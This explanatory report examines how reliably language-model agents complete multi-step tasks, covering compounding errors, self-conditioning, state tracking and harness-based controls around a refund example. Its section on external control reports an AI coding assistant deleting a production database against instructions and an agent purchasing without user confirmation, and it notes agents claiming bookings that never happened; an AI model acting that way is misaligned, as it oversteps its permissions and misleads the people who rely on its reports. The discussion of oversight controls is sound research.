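# Whether language models can be relied on to finish multi-step tasks, and when external control is needed

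## What reliability, emergence and external control mean here

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Through this training, models learn to translate, write software, work through mathematics and follow written procedures, without anyone programming each ability separately. Companies now use them for whole tasks, such as repairing a fault in a program or settling a customer's complaint, where one wrong step can spoil the result or send money to the wrong person. Researchers and engineers disagree about how reliably a model can finish such tasks correctly, and about when ordinary software should track the work, block wrong actions or check the result.

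### Models, agents and harnesses

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software that turns this text into action is usually called a harness, the term used in Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* The harness sends the model a task, some instructions and a list of tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to use. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from on its next turn, and the loop repeats. An agent is a language model working in this loop, choosing actions and receiving their results.

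Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for questions of control, so here "harness" means all the ordinary software around the model, including any part that restricts what the model can do. The agent's environment is the files, databases and payment systems it acts on. Anthropic points out that a test score for "an agent" always measures a model and a harness together.

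### The dispute over emergent abilities

An emergent capability is an ability that nobody programmed and appears as developers scale models up and train them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used a stricter definition: smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' performance curve. One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For three-digit addition alone, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at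 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues recognized a weakness in this kind of evidence, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide steady improvement. On six of their tasks, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer was already rising at model sizes where the test score stayed flat. They still thought that all-or-nothing scoring did not fully explain the jumps in performance, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which ask for a single label.

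*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed this weakness into a full alternative explanation for emergence. Suppose the probability p that a model gets one digit right rises smoothly with size. If an answer counts only when all L digits are right, and errors are roughly independent, the score is about p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 20% to 50% lifts the score from 0.03% to only 3%, while an equal gain from 50% to 80% lifts it to 33%. The number of wrong digits, roughly L(1 − p), falls by 1.5 each time, from 4 to 2.5 and then to 1.

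Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers along these lines, and the jumps in multiplication and addition became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules, either exact match with the target text or a multiple-choice grade of one or zero. They concluded that the scoring had produced some of the reported cases of emergence, but not that emergence never happens.

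Berti and colleagues have since objected that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Their survey covers work by Du and colleagues in which performance still jumped under graded scoring, and a statistical study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile such findings. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size from different random starting points, and the runs split into a group that learned the task and a group that failed. Individual runs therefore show a jump, while the chance that a run learns the task rises smoothly with model size.

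Which side is right matters little to a shop that wants its refunds paid correctly, because both sides describe how an ability grows with scale, not how often a model that has the ability still gets the task wrong. The jump in three-digit addition ended at 80% accuracy, which leaves one sum in five wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues blame the illusion on all-or-nothing scoring, but that is the right way to score work like refunds, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit out of five is still wrong.

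### Ability, rate and guarantee

People often confuse three claims about an agent: that it can do a task, that it succeeds at the task in some measured share of attempts, and that its work is guaranteed to have some property.

A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but measuring how often it succeeds takes repeated trials. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but, as Anthropic calculates, only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The 98% matters to a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, while the 42% matters to a shop, because it is the chance that three customers in a row all get what they should. The chance of completing every step within one task is calculated the same way, by multiplying the steps' success rates.

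A success rate also leaves out much of what engineers mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take four questions from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. They ask whether a system behaves the same way when someone runs it again, whether it keeps working when a tool fails or a user rewords the request, whether its stated confidence matches its actual chance of success, and how much harm its failures do. They wanted measures that do not simply repeat accuracy, so for consistency of outcome they compute (2p − 1)² on each task, where p is the success rate. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

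A guarantee is a statement that a property holds in every run, given stated assumptions. The property can be narrow. For example, a guarantee that a shop never pays the same refund twice does not cover whether the customer deserved the money. A guarantee also depends heavily on its assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with provable properties, makes this explicit by building every guarantee from three parts. A specification states the property the system should satisfy, a world model describes how the environment behaves, and a verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification relative to that model.

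The operating-system kernel seL4 is a well-documented example from ordinary software. Its developers produced a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code matches an abstract specification. Their paper, *seL4*, states that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. On some processors, a later automatic check of the compiled program removed the need to trust the compiler, but other assumptions remain. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, which excludes timing leaks, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that proofs of this kind "can never be absolute".

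A refund desk has the same dependence on a smaller scale. A program that refuses any second refund on an order protects the shop only if the rule is right, the program has no bug, and the payment provider correctly reports whether the first refund went through. The rule could be wrong because some orders properly get two partial refunds.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund. The shop's agent has to identify the customer, find the order, check the return policy, get a manager's approval if the refund exceeds, say, 100 dollars, pay once, record the payment and notify the customer. Code can check much of this.

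| Step | What code can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | The login or account number matches a customer record | Which of two similar accounts an unclear message refers to |
| Find the order | The order exists and belongs to that customer | Which purchase a vague complaint is about |
| Check the policy | Purchase date, price, item category, earlier refunds | Whether the item counts as "unused" |
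| Get approval above the limit | The amount, and an approval entry from someone with authority | Whether the manager should agree |
| Pay once | The amount equals the authorised amount, with no earlier payment for this refund | Nothing, if the earlier steps are right |
| Record the payment | An entry exists and matches the payment | Whether a written explanation is accurate |
| Notify the customer | A message went out and gives the right amount | Whether the message promises or implies anything untrue |

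The task state is the record of which steps are done, open, blocked or cancelled. A failure is state-decidable if software can recognise it from the task state alone, without interpreting free text. Two examples are payment before approval and a case closed without payment.

Code does not always check the steps that it could check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk where the payment tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment interface would. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, the tools enforce some rules, such as rejecting a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but leave others for the agent to follow. A run can end with the right database entries even if the agent skipped the customer confirmation that the policy requires.

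Mohammadi also planted faults in correct runs and checked the runs with eight coded rules. The rules caught all 50 refunds that skipped the eligibility check and all 50 for an unauthorised amount. They caught none of the 50 replies with an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the case, because no rule covered the text of the reply.

The approval step depends on which record is checked. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a much larger refund than the agent may offer, and Finance has not given the necessary approval. The agent's reply is wrong if it promises the refund or claims that the agent has passed the request to Finance. In another task, the customer has written on the ticket that a staff member promised a full refund. That comment is only a claim, whereas an entry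 in the approval system is a receipt, meaning evidence from the environment that a step took place, independent of anything the model wrote. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight whether or not the reservation exists in the database.

Of the seven steps, the policy check is the hardest to write as code. Amazon's return policy, for example, accepts items in "unused condition", which people can reasonably interpret differently. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 return scenarios written around ambiguities in that policy. All four models reached the same resolution in 4.2% of the scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Human annotators also disagreed substantially when they marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks, so the disagreement comes at least as much from the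 policy as from the models. When the researchers gave the agent a fixed rule for each ambiguity, its score for keeping to the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. A shop can reduce the judgement this step requires by defining the ambiguous terms in its policy beforehand.

### Three positions

Some people expect better models to become dependable enough without special controls. They can point to limits that scale later removed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected the model's design and suggested changing it. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, a much larger model without that change, scored above chance. Practical work has improved quickly too. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software faults, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. A dependable system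 also doesn't have to be perfect. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator works to a target rate of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Fixed rules also make mistakes. Anthropic describes how its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. On this view, hand-written controls are limited to what their designers understood when they wrote them, and a capable model will eventually do better without them.

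Others hold that some domains need external state control, which is software outside the model that holds the task state and decides which actions may take effect. It usually combines a state machine with a gate. A state machine is a finite set of states, such as "awaiting approval" and "paid", with explicit rules for moving between them. A gate checks a proposed action and can refuse it. On this view, even a very reliable model should not be trusted to determine whether a manager approved a refund, because a few lines of code can look that up in a database. Similarly, a better model would make double payment less likely, but a gate that allows only one payment per refund prevents it as long as the gate's assumptions hold.

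Supporters of external control can cite incidents such as two mentioned by Rabanser and colleagues: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* attributes such risks to the step where model output becomes outside action, which makes them hard to manage through the model alone. It adds that a modest model can perform more dependably in a harness that stores its memory and constrains destructive actions. Even the flight-booking loophole looks different to people responsible for a policy, and Borkakoty and colleagues cite it as a valid but unintended outcome.

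Another option is to control only the model's output. The model does the work in any order, and a verifier, a program that checks finished work against a specification, accepts or rejects it. The case for this is strongest where checking the work is much easier than doing it. A proof checker can confirm a long proof without any account of how someone found it, and a test suite can reject a faulty program whoever wrote it. Trust in the result then depends on the specification and the verifier. If both are sound, a weaker model will have more of its work rejected, but no wrong result will be accepted.

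For the refund, the agent would prepare the full case, including the order, amount, approval and message, and a check would take place before anything reached the bank or the customer. The check might resemble Anthropic's worked example of grading a refund agent. In that example, code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no larger than 100 and that the system lists it as processed. A second model judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up.

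## How small errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each of the seven refund steps right 99% of the time, it completes all seven correctly in about 93% of cases, so roughly one refund in 15 goes wrong. Over 100 steps at the same accuracy, its chance of making no errors drops to 37%. This compounding is the usual argument against trusting language models with long tasks. Real runs often violate both of the argument's assumptions, sometimes in ways that make success more likely.

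### The compounding formula

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. As with the digits of a sum, the chance of getting t independent steps right in a row is p^t. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^t = s and taking logarithms gives

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the two assumptions behind this result. Every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task.

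| Step accuracy | Success over 7 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 93% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.93% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 steps | about 100 steps |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | about 69,000 steps | about 1,000 steps |

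To complete 1,000 steps with 99% success, a model can make only about one error in 100,000 steps. Whatever its accuracy per step, the number of steps it can complete with 99% success is about 1/69 of the number it can complete with 50% success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 690-step task can therefore complete only about ten steps with 99% success.

People draw opposite conclusions from this formula. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains in step accuracy also compound. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. A test of single steps would show progress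 slowing while the horizon kept doubling. The research organisation METR has measured a doubling about every seven months, with task length defined as the time people need to do the task.

How people use the improvement determines which conclusion matters more. A refund still takes seven steps when models get better, so its success rate rises towards 100%. But if a company assigns longer tasks as soon as its agents can finish half of them, half of its tasks will keep failing.

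### Keeping a running total

To test the assumptions, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They ran Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

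All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step. Accuracy stayed close to perfect when the researchers tested lookup and addition separately, so the errors came from combining them while keeping a running total. Models can keep up an easier update for longer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that they kept a written counter accurate, which they only had to increase by one, where they failed to keep the running total accurate.

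Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The scoring checked each update against the model's own previous total, so an old mistake did not count twice. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. As the researchers added errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors once its context contains its own earlier ones.

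Larger models handled long tasks better, but were still prone to self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but got worse as the errors in it increased. This may be because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the same effects in long written answers, where the length and correctness of the earlier text both affected the accuracy of what followed.

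Thinking before answering removed self-conditioning on the running-total task. When Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, writing out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: the models learned to think this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, and the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, because the checks filled the context and the models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

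Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are from 2025, and the developers have since replaced all three models. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, so requiring 99% accuracy instead of 80% would cut its limit from 2,176 steps to about 98.

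Later work suggests that thinking does not fully solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts contained errors with a similar structure to the old ones. The effect persisted when the models received outside feedback, and even when they correctly assessed the earlier attempts. This result probably differs from the running-total result because the tasks differ. A model can ignore its old totals and add everything up again, whereas a failed attempt at a reasoning problem gives it a wrong method to copy.

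### Errors with a common cause

Self-conditioning links errors through the text that a model reads. Raju and Netrapalli propose in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026) that errors also have a common cause inside the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight earlier tokens, such as words or digits, when producing the next one. When a model adds two long numbers, each digit of the answer depends on only two digits and a carry. If the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, the resulting noise builds up as the input gets longer. Once the noise crosses a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

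If each output token had its own independent chance r of being wrong, accuracy would be (1 − r)^length, which is the compounding formula again. Raju and Netrapalli found that this fits their data badly. They explain that a model uses the same slightly inaccurate attention settings throughout a run, so if it misrepresents an early token, that mistake contributes noise to every later step. Because the errors are correlated, they model the largest error in the whole run instead of multiplying separate chances. Their formula is

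accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where c is the length of the task, r is now a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly take the place of the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. Their ratio is the probability that a sum of q squared, normally distributed errors stays below the threshold.

The resulting curve stays almost flat near 100% and then drops steeply. In one of their tasks, the model repeatedly multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. With the values they fitted for Gemini 2.5 Flash (r ≈ 0.0000964 and q ≈ 13.9), the formula gives 50% accuracy at about 104 steps. It gives over 99.9% at half that length and about 0.2% at double, whereas a compounding curve through the same midpoint gives 71% and 25%. For tasks like this, a perfect score at 50 steps is weak evidence of how the model will perform at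 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three models, using about 200,000 prompts. It matched the measured accuracy well in most cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model was switching between methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they told it to use one method, the formula fit.

Raju and Netrapalli use these results to dispute Shojaee and colleagues' claim that models' reasoning collapses on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which a player moves disks between towers. They gave the models an explicit rule for every move, so there was nothing left to work out, and accuracy still collapsed at long lengths. They conclude that the cause was an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The test with the rule supplied is stronger evidence for this than the shape of the curve,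 because a version of the formula for uncorrelated noise fits about equally well on average. A change of prompt also supports their explanation. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place value, which makes the relevant digits easier to pick out, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt.

### Whether errors become more frequent during a run

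Comparing success rates on short and long tasks cannot show whether a model's error rate changes as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%. The average rate at the start is about 2.6%. After 50 steps, most of the runs that are still correct are on tasks with the lower rate, so the average across all remaining runs is below 0.5%, although the rate never changed within any task. Zhao (2026) rejects a common reading of METR's data for this reason in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The philosopher Toby Ord first argued that the data fitted a constant error rate, and later that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the same curve can come from tasks whose error rates fall, stay constant or rise.

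Zhao's own experiments avoid the problem by giving a model the same steps in both a short task and a longer one. They use Raju and Netrapalli's chain of calculations. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on, ran each of 100 chains eight times at each length. In the first experiment, 87% of runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 72% did when it continued to step 48. In the second, among runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed during the next six steps when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it ran to step 48.

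The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the difference, even though they added only 144 tokens. The gap between 48-step and 96-step tasks was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at 31.5 percentage points, and the longer lists explained about half of it. So a model's accuracy on a step depends on the rest of the task, even if the model thinks before answering.

Errors also accumulated faster in the second half of the long runs. If the error rate had stayed level or fallen, the chance of completing 48 steps would have been at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the measured success rate was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. Restarting this way only works if something can supply an intermediate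 value known to be correct.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models in 10,664 trials of four artificial tasks. In the task closest to real agent work, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16. If each step had stayed as accurate as in the eight-link chains, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with 16. The success rates in this test are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 trials.

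Across Mittal's longer runs, step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Part of this drop may come from models reusing wrong values from earlier steps, an effect that Sinha and colleagues' scoring excludes. A compounding curve still fit the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly, much as Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts. Mittal also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 0.61, but the compounding formula gives about 2% (0.61^8).

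The two studies found opposite effects from shortening the context. Sinha and colleagues found that a Gemma3 model kept its total correct for longer when given only the most recent turns. In Mittal's tests, success fell faster as tasks grew when the history was shortened, and Mittal suggests that this removed earlier reasoning the model still needed. The running-total task is unusually well suited to a short context because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

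*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that success falls faster than compounding predicts, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. Across 23,392 runs by ten models, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. But success did not fall between long and very long tasks, and the study compares different tasks, which is the weakness Zhao describes.

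Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic work in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, using the HORIZON benchmark. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so repeating a failed click does not make a task longer. They lengthened tasks in stages, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in over 3,100 runs on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

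As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or declined slowly, then dropped sharply. The drop came at shorter lengths for website tasks than for database and operating system tasks, and even small extensions made the robot tasks much harder. A language model sorted the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on 40 runs. Bad plans for parts of the task and forgotten instructions became more common in longer tasks. The researchers conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but they tested only two models, which is weak evidence for a claim about scale. Longer tasks also need more complicated plans, so the sharp drop reflects harder steps as well as more of them.

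### When an agent can recover

Many errors are not fatal, though the compounding formula treats them all as if they were. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels each step of a run separately, so a successful run can include an error that a later step offset. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) show how much repair can matter, using a simple model in which a run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. In their example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, about 60% survive.

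The improvement follows from the rates of repair and final failure. At each step, an outstanding error has a 25% chance of being repaired and a 5% chance of becoming fatal, so one error in six is eventually fatal. This lowers the rate of fatal errors from 3% to 0.5% per step, which gives about a 61% chance of completing 100 steps (0.995^100). The compounding formula therefore still works for an agent that recovers, provided that p counts only the errors it fails to repair. An agent with 99% step accuracy would have to repair about 999 of every 1,000 errors to have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

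An agent can only fix errors it notices. A programming agent often gets an error message when its code fails, but a wrong running total looks no different from a correct one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that without outside feedback, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it, and sometimes make it worse. Feedback helps, but an error can still make the next attempt harder. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite figures showing that edits by SWE-agent, an early coding agent that used GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

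Agents also overlook evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully corrected it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief. A language model labelled the runs, without a second human check, and the sample contains only failures, so the study can't measure how often recovery works.

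Some of the most hopeful evidence comes from a task with exact intermediate results. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model calculate MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The method repeated the basic operations and compared the answers, which can catch an error before later steps build on it. The paper presents the result as evidence against the pessimistic reading of the formula for compounding errors.

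The error must also be reversible. An agent that opens the wrong order can look again without harm if it notices before it pays. Once money has gone to the wrong customer, correcting the agent's own record does not bring it back. Restarting from a saved earlier state can add to the damage, because the agent may have no record of what it did after that state was saved. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research on such systems, where a restored agent can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

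## How models lose track of where they are in a procedure

A restored agent can pay a refund twice because its context is its only record of the case. An ordinary refund program keeps the status of each case in a variable and overwrites it when something changes. A language model has no such variable, and its parameters stay fixed while it works, so before every action it has to work out from its context which steps are done. That context still contains every outdated statement.

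In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models for a running record of which objects were in which boxes. Each short text described objects going into, coming out of or moving between seven boxes, and ended with a question about what one box contained. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal values. At the last word of the question, probes on CodeLlama-13B identified whether an object was in the box in question with close to 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes for the location of every object mentioned stayed below 30%. The model gathered the relevant facts once the question showed which box mattered, rather than keeping track of all the boxes as it read.

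The model also combined those facts all at once instead of in order. When an object left a box, the model attached a tag that suppressed the object's name everywhere, not just for that box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, which they then found in the models' answers. The models in this study are small or old by current standards, and they answered without writing out any reasoning.

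### Why exact state is unforgiving

Exclusive-or (XOR) shows why some kinds of state are much harder to reconstruct than others. The XOR of several values, each 0 or 1, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The XOR of 1, 0 and 1 is therefore 0, and changing any one of the three turns it into 1. Someone who knows only two of the three values has to guess the result, whereas in a majority vote, two values that agree settle it.

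Longer chains are worse. If a model misreads each of n values with independent probability e, it gets the XOR right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

At an error rate of 1%, this gives 97% for three values but only 54% for 128, little better than a coin flip.

Whether this problem arises can depend on how people keep records. If each entry in a refund case gives the current status, such as "approved" or "approval withdrawn", only the latest entry matters. If the entries say only that the approval status changed, the current status depends on every entry, as in XOR.

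*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state into four levels of difficulty. From easiest to hardest, they are values that never change, like an order number; values that are replaced by new ones, like the status of a case; values that change relative to their old value, like the total refunded so far; and values that are swapped between two variables. The accompanying test, StateBench, requires a model to give the final values after a long list of updates. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on the two easier levels. On relative changes and swaps, they fell to the level of guessing when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

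Some newer model designs do carry a state forward. Gated DeltaNet, for example, updates a fixed-size table of numbers with every token. StateBench trained small models on its tasks with at most 256 updates, and those using Gated DeltaNet tracked the three easier kinds of state without error over 64,000 updates. Small transformers, the design behind most current language models, lost accuracy on lists longer than those they had trained on. The advantage of Gated DeltaNet did not carry over to general-purpose training. Olmo-3-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines both designs, was only about 90% accurate on replaced values and no better than guessing on swaps.

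### A circuit that models solved only by running code

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) used XOR to test whether models can track exact state. "OOD" (out-of-distribution) problems are unlike those in a model's training data. The test uses a hidden circuit whose output is the XOR of many terms. Each term has its own on/off switch and uses three of 12 input bits. It equals 1 if its switch is on and all three of its bits are 1.

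At depth g, the model receives the first g terms in full and 32 rows of data. Each row lists the switches, the 12 bits and the output. In every row, the switch for the next term is on and all later switches are off. The model has to name the three bits that the next term uses. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

To solve a row, the model evaluates the known terms and cancels them from the output, which leaves the value of the unknown term. If the two known terms are 1 and 0 and the output is 1, the unknown term must be 0, because the XOR of 1, 0 and 0 is 1. If the model gets either known term wrong, it gets 1 for the unknown term instead. After solving every row, it looks for the three bits that are 1 in every row where the unknown term is 1.

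Koplow and colleagues designed the test so that only this calculation would work. They drew the bits for each term at random, so the known terms contain no hint about the next one. The data alone also reveals almost nothing, because each switched-on term equals 1 only slightly more than half the time, and mixing even two unknown terms into an output brings it within half a percentage point of a coin flip. That figure applies to single rows, so the researchers also ran simulated solvers that could combine rows. From depth 31 onwards, every solver that lacked part of the information failed. A solver with all the information needs more computation at larger depths, but no more rows.

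The tests used OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with reasoning set to high effort. In one condition, the models could also write and run code. Both models have since had successors.

| Depth | Sol 5.6, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
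| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Sol's score of 96% at depth 255 is based on 46 answers and excludes four requests that failed because the provider's servers were overloaded. Counting those four as wrong lowers the score to 88%.

Unlike in self-conditioning, the models' own past mistakes could not have caused the collapse, because each trial started from a correct list of earlier terms and scored a single step that depended on a long history. At depth 255, about 128 known terms are switched on in each row. If a model evaluated each of them with 99% accuracy, its value for the unknown term would be right only 54% of the time.

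Writing a program might help a model by leading it to a better method, or because an error message gives it another chance to think. To separate these effects from running the code, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models, the thinking versions of Qwen3 4B and 30B, solve a step at depth 31 with code. They then left the whole exchange in context, including the working program and its output, and told each model that it could no longer run code. For the next step, the model received new data and had one attempt and up to three revisions. The 4B model scored 0.2% on the first attempt and 0% after revisions, while the 30B model stayed at 0.4%, both no better than guessing. Having a correct program in context did not help these models carry out the steps themselves. The check was not repeated on Sol or Opus.

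### What models can track in writing

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) uses a task closer to everyday business procedures than 128 chained XORs. A model follows a state machine whose rules are all in its prompt. The states have names such as "cat" and "desk", the actions have names such as "red" and "fast", and each rule gives the next state for a given state and action. On each turn, the model receives one action and must output the new state. Its previous reply already contains the current state, so it only has to find and apply the right rule.

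With four states and five actions, the best of the Qwen models, Qwen3-235B, completed only about 50% of tasks correctly. On two machines with 80 rules each, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100% accuracy over 50 steps with 40 states and two actions, but only about 50% with two states and 40 actions. If errors were independent, 50% would correspond to about 98.6% accuracy per step. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble picking one rule out of 40 similar ones rather than remembering its state. They recommend procedures with many simple decisions over those with a few complicated ones.

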